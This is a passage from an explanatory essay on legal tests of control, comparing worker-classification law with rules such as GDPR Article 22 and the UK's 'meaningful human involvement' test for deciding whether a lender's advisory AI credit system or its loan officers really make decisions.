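| B. Is the work outside the magazine's usual business? | No | Not met |
| C. Does the writer have an established business? | Yes | Met |
| *All three conditions required* | | *Employee* |

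The tests give different answers because magazines are in the business of publishing articles. Other factors can outweigh that fact under the economic reality test, but not under the ABC test. The plumber who repairs a shop's bathroom would be a contractor under both. Judges who agree about the facts can also reach different answers when they weigh the factors. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that truck drivers who delivered coal for a coal company were contractors. Three of the dissenters would have called them employees on the same record, and the fourth wanted the lower courts to reconsider the question.

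Only condition A is about control. Under B and C, a court asks whether the person is running a separate business, and a worker whom nobody supervises can still fail both. For the lender in the first section, the question is whether the advisory AI system's recommendation controls the outcome. Condition A has an obvious counterpart in that question, but B and C have none because software has no business of its own to establish. The test's burden of proof would be easier to apply to AI systems, since a lender can keep a record of every recommendation and final decision, while a rejected applicant normally sees only one letter.

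### How predictable are the rulings?

In *An Empirical Assessment of Employee vs Independent Contractor Status in Taxation*, Englebrecht and Dowis (2018) tested whether court rulings are as hard to predict as critics of the multi-factor tests suggest. They analysed U.S. Tax Court decisions using 20 factors that the federal tax authority published in 1987. Three factors were enough to predict 93% of the decisions: whether the firm supervised or instructed the worker, whether the relationship was continuing, and whether the firm could dismiss the worker. Two of these concern control. The statistical method picks out the factors that best fit past decisions, so it would probably be less accurate on new cases. Rulings also differed between male and female judges and across industries, but judges' political affiliation made no significant difference.

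A larger study, *Decisional Shortcuts and Selection Effects* (Alexander and Feizollahi, 2020), found a less reassuring pattern in 747 opinions in which federal district judges considered a worker's status without a full trial. The judges found the worker to be a contractor in 38% of them, and the worker's occupation strongly predicted the result. Alexander and Feizollahi suggest that judges use occupation as a shortcut because the law defines "employee" so poorly. Lawyers may then choose clients from occupations whose workers have won before, which would reinforce the pattern.

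Others have tried to use this regularity. *The use of AI in legal systems* (2023) assembled all 538 Canadian and 217 Californian worker classification cases from 2002 to 2021 to investigate whether AI could help decide them. Davidov thinks existing AI can predict with relatively high accuracy whether a court would call someone an employee, and he bases an enforcement proposal on this.

Multi-factor tests therefore seem more predictable than their long lists of factors suggest, at least in disputes that reach a judge. This doesn't much help a courier who wants to know whether to sue but has no database of judgments. Predictable rulings also aren't necessarily right, since a judge who relied on occupation alone would be easy to predict but would often overlook how a particular firm treated its workers. If someone drafts a long list of factors for AI systems, a few of them will probably decide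 most cases.

### Lost contract work

The main objection to the ABC test is that it also classifies as employees people who really are in business for themselves. California's legislature conceded this for many occupations, exempting 57 in AB 5, including doctors, lawyers and architects, and 52 more in an amendment a year later, including musicians, translators and writers like the one in the table. Voters then exempted app-based drivers through Proposition 22. Exempt workers may still be employees. Under section 2778 of the California Labor Code (2024), for example, courts return to *Borello* for professional services if the hiring firm proves several facts, including that the person has a business location, which may be their home.

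Critics also argue that firms respond to the test by dropping contractors without hiring them as employees. *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024), a study for the free-market Mercatus Center, mentions a New York Times report that Vox Media cut 200 freelance positions and cited AB 5 as the reason. The study used monthly survey data from 2011 to 2023, excluding exempt occupations, to compare California before and after September 2019 with 15 states and the District of Columbia, which had all kept a common law test. Relative to those places, self-employment in California fell by 10.5% and total employment by 4.4%. The study found no reliable increase in traditional employment. If firms had simply turned their contractors into employees, traditional employment would have risen and total employment would have stayed about the same.

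Palagashvili and colleagues acknowledge that employment in California and the comparison states did not consistently follow parallel trends before AB 5, which makes it hard to say what the law caused. In the quarter of occupations where self-employment had been most common, self-employment fell by 17.7%, traditional employment rose by 10.2%, and total employment did not change significantly, which is roughly what supporters of AB 5 had hoped for. The steepest fall in total employment, 10.6%, came in the quarter with the second-lowest rate of self-employment. The law had fewer self-employed people to affect there, so something else may well explain part of that fall.

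*The Labor Market Effects of Codifying the New Jersey ABC Test* (Palagashvili and Sharfuddin, 2025) makes a stronger claim. It reports on a study of nine states with ABC tests between 1990 and 2024 that found the tests reduced self-employment by 6.43%, payroll employment by 4.73% and total employment by 4.79%. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin describe these effects as causal and suggest that legitimate contractors lost work without getting jobs. That could explain the fall in self-employment but does not obviously explain the fall in payroll employment. In the data for the AB 5 study, payroll workers outnumber the self-employed by about ten to one. At that ratio, the percentages imply that more than seven payroll jobs disappeared for every self-employed person who stopped working. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin admit that their data cannot identify the mechanism.

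They also argue that misclassification is too rare to justify such a broad test. Random state audits find that 1% to 4% of workers are misclassified, and they conclude from this that at least 95% of contractor relationships are legitimate. But they describe those percentages as shares of all workers, not of contractors. Palagashvili and colleagues estimate that between 10% and 29% of Americans rely mainly on contract work. Together, the two ranges imply that about 3% to 40% of the workers firms call contractors could be misclassified.

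Defenders of the test can accept that some contract work will disappear. The California Supreme Court reasoned that if people could waive the minimum wage, firms would hire them over workers who wanted it, and competitors who obeyed the law would lose business. The court also pointed out that employees need not have fixed schedules, since firms can let them choose their hours and decline assignments. Economic Policy Institute estimates show that misclassification also costs social insurance funds money. These are good reasons for a strict test where misclassification is common, but they are less persuasive for a freelance writer who already has five clients and may lose one.

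A similarly blunt rule for AI would have a similar drawback. If the law presumed that every AI system used in a lender's core business makes the decisions, and didn't let the lender rebut this by showing how its officers work, it would treat a lender whose officers read every file the same as one whose officers sign without looking.

### The European presumption

The European Union's Platform Work Directive also presumes employment, but only where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, and the platform then has to prove that the person is self-employed (Thoughts of European's blog post *Zero for 27*, 2026). The Directive applies to digital platforms such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.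 The member states' governments adopted the Directive in October 2024, with only Germany abstaining. It also regulates automated decisions about workers and gives workers a right to human review of those decisions.

A driver in California can rely on the presumption by showing only that they worked for pay. A courier in Europe must first point to facts that show control, and each country's own rules about who is an employee determine whether the platform can then rebut the presumption. The European rule protects genuine freelancers better than condition B does, but it requires more of the claimant. Couriers can at least describe the instructions and penalties they get from an app, but a loan applicant knows nothing about how the lender's officers treat recommendations and would find it hard to use a presumption that depended on such facts.

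An EU directive generally needs national legislation to take effect, and the deadline for this one was December 2, 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that the other 23 member states missed it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Haász (2026) lists those three and Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the remaining countries were debating bills. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, was still asking for a draft that autumn, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes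 nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Stawiska adds that unions fear some countries will weaken their existing labour laws instead.

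## Does control mean holding a power or using it?

Courts that look past a contract's label still have to decide whether to consider the control a firm holds or the control it uses. Reserved control is a power someone holds but may never use, such as a firm's right to tell a worker how to do a job. Exercised control is a power someone uses, or whose effect shows in what happens. Many firms have both, so judges often don't need to choose between them. Under condition A of California's ABC test, a worker must be free of control both on paper and in practice.

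The choice between holding a power and using it is harder to avoid when a lender's loan officers are allowed to override an AI system's recommendations but almost never do. If an unused power counts as control, the officers decide who gets a loan, but if control requires using the power, the system probably decides. Two regulators could therefore agree that the label "advisory" proves nothing and still disagree about who decides at the same lender.

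### The right to give orders

The common law test counts a right to control someone's work, even if the right is not used. In *White v Troutbeck* (2013), English courts considered a man who looked after a country estate for an owner who was rarely there. An employment tribunal decided that he was not an employee, because nobody controlled his work from day to day. The appeal courts disagreed, because the owner had kept the right to give him instructions and did not lose it by leaving him to get on with the job.

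The California Supreme Court took the same view in *Ayala v. Antelope Valley Newspapers* (2014). The trial judge had refused to let newspaper carriers sue as a group because the publisher supervised some of them more closely than others. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have compared the rights the publisher had over each carrier under its standard contract, not how often it used those rights.

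An experienced worker needs few instructions, so a court that considered only the orders a firm gave would tend to classify the most competent employees as contractors. The test's origin in accident claims also helps explain the rule. If a firm had the authority to prevent its worker's carelessness, it makes sense to hold the firm responsible whether or not it used that authority.

### The federal rules of 2021, 2024 and 2026

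The U.S. Labor Department has changed its position on reserved control twice since 2021. Its rules interpret federal wage law, and courts can disagree with them. The January 2021 rule treated the parties' actual practice as more relevant than what was contractually or theoretically possible, according to the Department's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024). That 2024 rule replaced the earlier one and dropped the provision, which the Department said had "minimized the relevance" of an employer's unused rights. The new rule listed reserved control among the things to consider.

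The Department of Labor (2025) told its investigators to stop applying the 2024 rule, and in February 2026 it proposed restoring the old ranking, which treats unused powers as evidence, but weaker evidence than what people do. The department's proposal, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), gives two examples. A business's authority to supervise or discipline someone may be of little relevance if the business never uses it. A worker's freedom to negotiate prices or work for competitors means less if something prevents the worker from using it in practice. The final rule of November 19, 2026 keeps this ranking in almost the same words, according to J News Network's *Labor Department finalizes rule restoring streamlined test* (2026).

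The department traces this idea to cases such as *Bartels v. Birmingham* (1947), in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided who employed the members of dance bands for social security purposes. A standard contract gave the dance hall complete control over the musicians, but the bandleader chose, trained and paid them. The Court held that the hall's control on paper did not make it the employer. Similarly, a lender can easily write a policy that gives officers "full authority to override", so that wording alone doesn't show that the officers control the decisions.

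Evidence of what happens in practice can help either the company or the worker. In *Saleem v. Corporate Transportation Group* (2017), a federal appeals court held that drivers of chauffeured "black cars" were contractors, partly because they had in fact driven for competitors and turned down jobs without serious consequences. In *Brant v. Schneider National* (2022), a truck driver could choose his routes and hire helpers on paper, but he said he could not do so in practice, and those freedoms did not help the company. The court did give weight to a power the company had reserved, the right to collect large amounts of data about his driving and end the contract because of it. A driver under what the judges called "the constant threat of termination" has reason to behave as if the company were about to use that power.

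The federal approach also differs from Lord Leggatt's in *Uber* on whether control counts when the law requires it. Lockridge (2026) reports in *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* that, under the new rule, a trucking company that makes drivers take drug tests and follow safety rules generally isn't exercising control that suggests employment. Leggatt refused to discount what Uber had to do under minicab licensing rules. A lender might say that it makes officers justify every departure from a recommendation only because anti-discrimination law requires consistency. On Leggatt's reasoning, the requirement would still count as a constraint on the officers, but the American rule would give the lender an argument for not counting it.

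### Australia: the contract without its label

In *Personnel Contracting* (2022), Australia's High Court showed that judges can reject the label a contract gives a worker and still refuse to consider how the work was done in practice. Daniel McCourt, a British backpacker, signed up with a labour-hire company that sent him to work on building sites in Perth. His contract called him a self-employed contractor. Most of the judges held that if a written contract covers the whole relationship, and nobody argues that it is a sham, a court should classify the relationship by the rights and duties in the contract. How the parties behaved afterwards was generally irrelevant. McCourt had promised in the contract to cooperate with the company and the builder in every respect, which gave the company a right to control his work, so the court held that he was an employee.

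The same method led to the opposite result in *ZG Operations v Jamsek*, decided on the same day. Two truck drivers had worked for one business for almost 40 years, first as employees and then through partnerships with their wives. The partnerships owned the trucks and contracted with the business. The High Court held that the drivers were not employees.

Parliament rejected this method for the country's main employment statute. Since August 26, 2024, the Fair Work Act has required courts to consider "the real substance, practical reality and true nature of the relationship", including how the parties perform the contract as well as its terms. Contractors who earn above a set amount can opt out of this test. The High Court's approach still governs the ordinary meaning of "employee" outside the Act, including in tax law. An Australian can therefore be an employee for one purpose and a contractor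 for another, because courts consider actual practice under the Act but rely on contractual rights elsewhere.

### Referees and what happens after the match

*HMRC v PGMOL* (2024) does not clearly support either view. PGMOL provides referees for English professional football. HMRC, the tax authority, argued that PGMOL employed a group of part-time referees, most of whom had other jobs and worked mainly below the Premier League. During a match the referee has the final say, and nobody from PGMOL can step in. A tribunal had counted this as a reason to find that PGMOL had too little control.

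The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer doesn't need to be able to intervene while someone is working. The referees had accepted duties about their conduct before and during matches, assessors marked their performance, and PGMOL could discipline them or withhold future matches. The court held that this was enough control for an employment contract. It then sent the case back to the tribunal to decide, in light of all the other facts, whether the referees were employees.

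A referee who knows that an assessor is in the stand may make different decisions from the first minute. The prospect of a sanction a week later can therefore affect the match, even if the sanction never comes. Where that effect shows in the referee's decisions, the company has exercised control, even though it never gives an order during play.

### Four answers for one lender

None of these rules applies to AI systems, but each suggests a different way to classify the lender.

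| Approach | Main evidence about the lender | Who decides, if officers may override but almost never do |
|---|---|---|
| Common law right to control; Australia's High Court in 2022 | The authority that the policy gives officers | The officers |
| U.S. rule of 2024 | The policy and the practice, with no fixed ranking | Depends on whether the power to override affects anything |
| U.S. rules of 2021 and 2026 | Mainly the practice, with the policy as weaker evidence | Probably the system |
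| *PGMOL* | The duties people have accepted, and what can happen to them afterwards | Depends on what follows when an officer disagrees |

Copying a rule from employment law could also reverse its effect. When a court counts a firm's unused powers over a worker, the worker is more likely to gain employment rights. In the lender's case, the human reviewer holds the unused power, and counting it makes the system look advisory. The applicant would then lose the protection of rules on automated decisions, which would benefit the lender.

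An officer's power to override is also comparable to a worker's freedom under a contract, such as the car valeters' right to send substitutes in *Autoclenz*. On this comparison, the important question is whether officers could really use the power. A manager can make it theoretical, without removing it from the policy, by marking down everyone who departs from a recommendation.

An officer can have real power to overrule a system and rarely need to use it. Suppose one officer spends ten minutes on each file, checks the applicant's income and debts, and agrees with the system 199 times out of 200. Another signs 200 files without reading them and overrules the system on one because the applicant is a neighbour. Both have the same record of overrides, but only the first is judging the applications. A regulator who looks at practice therefore has to examine what officers do before they agree,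 and whether they face any consequences for disagreeing. Even if practice is what counts, the regulator can conclude that the system decides only if the officers exercise little independent judgement.

### Who adjusts to an unused power?

The best reason to count unused powers as control is that people adjust to them. The Labor Department said in 2024 that an employer's reserved rights "may strongly influence the behavior of the worker" even if the employer never uses them. A truck driver who knows he could lose his contract because of his driving data does not need a warning to slow down.

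An ordinary credit-scoring model cannot adjust this way. If the lender gave its officers the power to override scores on Monday and took it away on Tuesday, the model would give the same file the same score on both days. The power can affect the score only through a change to the model or its inputs.

One such route is feedback. A lender may retrain its system on the officers' final decisions, so that an override today changes recommendations next year. But the system then learns from overrides that officers actually made, so this route depends on officers using their power to override. If officers overturn one recommendation in 200, then 5,000 files produce 25 overrides and 4,975 decisions that match the system's recommendations. Unless the lender records how officers reached those decisions, no one can tell from the data whether they agreed after careful review or signed automatically.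 Retraining on these decisions would mostly reinforce what the system already recommends.

The officer's unused power to override is more likely to affect how the system is tuned, because people do the tuning. A vendor that fears losing the contract might make its model more lenient before any officer complains. The lender's own technical staff might change a threshold because they expect officers to reject certain refusals. Both anticipate the override much as a referee anticipates the assessor's report, and records of the changes could show that they did. This is human influence over the system, but it does not show that the officer decided a particular application. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues exclude design and training from their idea of human involvement for a similar reason.

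A language model told that an experienced officer will check its work might write a more cautious recommendation. But its instructions would be the same if the officer never opened the file, so any change would come from the wording and not from the officer's power.

Loan officers adjust to powers their manager has not used. They know that a manager may ask them to explain an override, compare their speed with that of their colleagues, or blame them if a borrower they approved against the system's advice stops paying. If officers follow recommendations to stay out of trouble, the manager's power increases the system's influence over who gets a loan, even if the manager has never disciplined anyone.

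The best argument for counting reserved control supports counting a power to the extent that someone or something responds to it, so it does not support the lender. Officers' power to override is weak evidence that humans decide if it doesn't change what the system recommends. A threat of discipline that keeps officers from overriding is good evidence that the system's recommendations, rather than the officers, settle the outcome.

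### Gates and switches

The lender can also reply that its officers use their power on every file, because no decision takes effect until one of them signs. On this view, signing is an exercise of control, so the human decides even if control is judged by practice.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a way to assess this reply by dividing human involvement according to its causal role. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is a switch if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. For example, an officer is a gate if refusals wait in a queue until the officer signs them, and a switch if refusals go out after 24 hours unless the officer objects. The two arrangements may look similar on a screen, but when the officer is off sick, refusals pile up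 under the first and go out under the second.

The same person can have different roles in different parts of a process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. A lender could require an officer's signature for refusals but send approvals automatically. Its officers would then be a gate for refusals only, and a policy that promised "human approval" without saying which decisions require it would hide the difference.

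A routine signature is still a gate, because the refusal would not take effect without it. But Baum and Laux do not conclude that whoever signs is exercising oversight. Their definition of a gate concerns whether the process produces a decision at all. An officer who signs everything is necessary for every refusal but has no effect on which applicants the lender refuses. The lender's reply therefore proves that its officers are part of the process, but not that they have real authority.

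A switch can sometimes give applicants more protection. Baum and Laux argue that attentive monitoring has value even when the person does not intervene, because they would have intervened if the output had been faulty. This second argument for counting an unused power doesn't require the system to adjust to anything, but it does require the person to be ready and able to notice the fault. It therefore doesn't apply to an officer who never reads the files, whether that officer is a gate or a switch.

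Baum and Laux also distinguish a person's causal role from how that person forms a judgement. Some reviewers could in principle reach the same judgement independently, and treat the system's output as extra information. Others see the case through the system, like a surgeon whose view of the tissue includes an AI-generated overlay. A loan officer who reads the application and then considers the score is in the first group. One who receives only the system's summary is closer to the surgeon, and may think hard about every file without being much of an independent check. Baum and Laux treat this as a matter of degree, which seems right, since even an officer who reads the full application may read it differently after seeing a low score.

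### How real authority moves

Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model helps explain how officers can keep signing decisions they no longer make. In the model, a boss has formal authority to choose a project, and a subordinate can propose one. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. The boss has probability *E* of learning which projects are good, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort, which they would rather avoid.

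An informed boss chooses the project that suits the boss best. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a favourite, and the boss accepts it because their interests overlap enough that the project is better for the boss than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority whenever only the subordinate is informed, which has probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the boss could reject every proposal.

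The loan officer corresponds to the boss and the system to the subordinate. If the system always has enough information to make a recommendation, *e* is 1, and if officers properly investigate one file in twenty, *E* is 0.05. The officers then have formal authority over every file, but the system has real authority over 95% of them.

The model also shows why officers might stop investigating. *B* is the benefit to the officer of the best decision, and α is the share of that benefit the officer can expect from following an informed recommendation. The gain from becoming informed is (1 − α*e*) × *B*. If *e* is 1 and α is 0.6, the officer gains 40% of *B* by investigating. If the system improves until α is 0.98, the officer gains only 2%, but a careful reading takes as long as before. An officer who stops reading may therefore be responding sensibly to a better system. However, *B* counts only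 the benefit to the officer, while most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant.

One part of Aghion and Tirole's model applies poorly to AI systems. Their subordinate has interests and chooses how hard to work, so a boss who investigates more often and overrules more proposals discourages the subordinate from looking for good ones. Companies may therefore have a reason to leave knowledgeable staff alone. A credit-scoring system does not lose motivation when an officer overrules it. The lender can ask officers to investigate more files without making the recommendations worse, and the main drawback is the time this takes.

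Authority can also shift without anyone deciding to shift it, when people have less time for each decision. Aghion and Tirole include overload and urgent decisions among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Suppose ten officers at a lender handle 5,000 applications a month. Working 20 eight-hour days, they have about 19 minutes for each application. If the lender grows to 20,000 applications a month and hires nobody, they have less than five. Every officer would still have the right to override and would still sign every decision, so a regulator who examined only their powers would find no change.

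## Which laws already ask whether a system really decides?

A regulator who suspected that the lender's officers had stopped deciding could already use some existing laws. Under European data protection rules, the lender's duties to an applicant depend on whether a human or a system made the decision, and judges have rejected companies' own accounts of who did. Several newer laws apply similar tests, though some let the company classify itself.

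### A loan refused in Germany

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked to see the data it held on her and to have some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions about contracts. A deployer makes much the same argument when it calls its system advisory, except that here the adviser and the official decision-maker were separate companies.

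The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ went to court, and the German judges asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

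The Court divided the rule into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a word the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which was easy to establish because software produced the score. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, so the Court looked at what lenders did with the score. The German judges had described a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court concluded that the score played a determining role, so producing it was itself a decision.

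The Court also argued from the rule's purpose. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be a preparatory step, and SCHUFA would escape Article 22. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She might be entitled to one from the bank, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court saw a risk of circumvention and "a lacuna in legal protection". Lord Leggatt had reasoned similarly in *Uber* when he refused to let the firm's own description settle whether a protective law applied to it.

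*SCHUFA* is less helpful for a lender that runs its own system. The Court's argument about the gap in protection concerned a situation with three parties, and a lender that makes its own recommendations can be asked to explain them. The Court also did not examine what the bank's staff did before they refused a loan. It relied on the German judges' finding, which amounts to a high follow rate for applicants with low scores. The follow rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the system's recommendation. A bank whose staff read every file and happened to agree with the scores could have the same rate as one whose staff simply followed them. The Court did not have to tell these banks apart, because it treated the score itself as the decision.

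### What follows from Article 22

The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may let a system decide only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

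The lender therefore has a lot to gain from saying that its officers decide. If they do, it needs none of these exceptions and owes applicants none of these safeguards, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. The GDPR's accountability principle requires a company to be able to show that it complies with data protection rules, so the lender cannot simply wait for an applicant to prove what happened inside its offices.

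### One score, two classifications

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot welcomed the judgment but pointed out that whether producing a score counts as a decision can depend on how a client uses it. If one bank rejected OQ solely because of her 85.96% score, producing it would be a decision, but if another bank treated it as one factor among several, producing the same score might not be. This is awkward for the agency, which has to give people some information before it processes their data, when it may not know how its clients will use the result. Landlords, employers and insurers use such scores too.

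Employment law similarly allows the same bookkeeper to be one firm's employee and another's contractor, because a control test classifies the relationship, not the person. But a firm knows how it treats its bookkeeper, whereas a credit agency may know little about how a particular bank uses the agency's scores. The agency could ask clients for that information in their contracts, but it would then depend on what they report about themselves.

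Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit agency's score as a decision. He compares this with the U.S. Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. His rule would be much easier to apply, but it would no longer depend on who decides, since it would cover even a score that a bank's staff barely consider.

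Later rulings have mostly extended the protection. In one case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several national decisions. Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22, and that November a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

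Governments also use preparatory scores. In 2024 the Dutch state secretary responsible for taxation asked the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, how Article 22 applied to software that selects tax returns and benefit applications. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A government could easily describe such software as mere preparation for an official's decision.

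### When is a reviewer only a token?

For a lender with its own system, the important word in Article 22 is "solely". In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European regulators rejected a literal reading of the word, which would let the lender avoid the rule by adding a signature. They said a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

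The Dutch authority has tried to turn this into something a company can check. In March 2025 it consulted on a draft of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which it based on existing guidelines, academic research, some court decisions and its staff's experience. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when a case calls for it. The final version, released in July 2025, also requires them to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

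That last requirement would rule out some diligent reviewers. An officer who spends ten minutes on the system's summary of an application, but can see nothing else, cannot consider what the system left out. That might include a medical emergency that led to a bankruptcy, the kind of circumstance that branch managers told Lee and colleagues their software missed.

The Dutch guidance also combines reserved and exercised control. The company must give the reviewer the power to override the system, and the reviewer must use it when there is reason to. A reviewer with no overrides isn't automatically a token reviewer, but the company would have to show that no override was warranted, or at least that someone had checked.

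### Uber's fraud reviewers

Dutch judges applied Article 22 to claims of human review before the *SCHUFA* ruling. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspected fraud, that a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before a driver was permanently removed. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

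The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than "purely symbolic". In another case that day, the court required Ola, another ride-hailing company, to be more transparent about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about drivers' work.

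The Uber ruling is probably the closest any court has come to a control test for an advisory system. Uber said that humans made the decisions and that two of them had to agree. The judges did not treat this rule as proof that anyone had exercised judgement. They held Uber's failure to provide evidence against it, as a California court would with a firm that could not prove one of the ABC test's conditions. But the ruling shows only that Uber's evidence was insufficient. The judges did not measure how often the employees disagreed with the software, and Uber might have lost even if its employees had investigated carefully but kept poor records.

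In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber a much larger amount, €824,990,000, in a case with simpler facts. The fine concerned deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed them if low ratings persisted. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention".

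Uber has appealed. It says its policies now include human review and that it no longer permanently removes drivers through automated systems alone (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). That change could make the next dispute more like the one in Amsterdam, because once a company adds a reviewer, a regulator can no longer rely on the absence of a human and has to find out what the reviewer does.

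### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have made the exception for contracts easier to use, because a lender could have argued that an automated decision was necessary for a loan contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

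National governments resisted the new structure. The first compromise text in the Council, where they negotiate, removed the change to Article 22 altogether, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second text restored part of it. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a version that keeps the prohibition and its exceptions. But an accompanying recital, which guides interpretation, would state that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to make the decision.

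The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and the two institutions must then negotiate, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Article 22 stays as it is until they agree.

The Commission's version kept the phrase "solely on automated processing", so courts would still have had to decide whether a reviewer's involvement was real. It would mainly have changed what follows from their ruling. If lenders could justify automated refusals more easily, they would have less reason to pretend that an officer decides. They would still have some reason, because a lender that admits to automation must offer applicants human intervention and a way to contest the result.

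### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on February 5, 2026. The phrase is in both the general rules (the UK GDPR) and the parallel rules for law enforcement in the Data Protection Act 2018. The statute now includes what European regulators had put in guidelines, so a British company can't argue that any human involvement, however slight, is enough.

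Anyone who applies the law-enforcement version must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and the general rules contain a similar instruction. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability or finances. A credit recommendation is a form of profiling, so the more an officer relies on it, the harder it is to call the officer's involvement meaningful. The British test therefore covers the system's contribution as well as the reviewer's conduct.

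With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to close a loophole companies had found, or to declare that a particular kind of quick check is sufficient. A court would then have to accept that check even if it changed nothing.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Britain now generally permits automated decisions, but restricts them more tightly when they use sensitive data such as health records. The company has to tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards,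 according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

The ICO published its detailed interpretation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft on March 31. It requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. Inside Privacy reports that the draft's criteria for a meaningful review include having a reviewer who is trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as human involvement, because that happens before there is a particular case to decide.

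The draft also excludes systems that merely apply a rule a human has already set, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type. A lender might claim this exclusion by arguing that its software only applies the managers' rule to decline everyone below a certain score. The argument looks weak, because the score comes from an analysis of the applicant, and the ICO treats outcomes that follow analysis as decisions.

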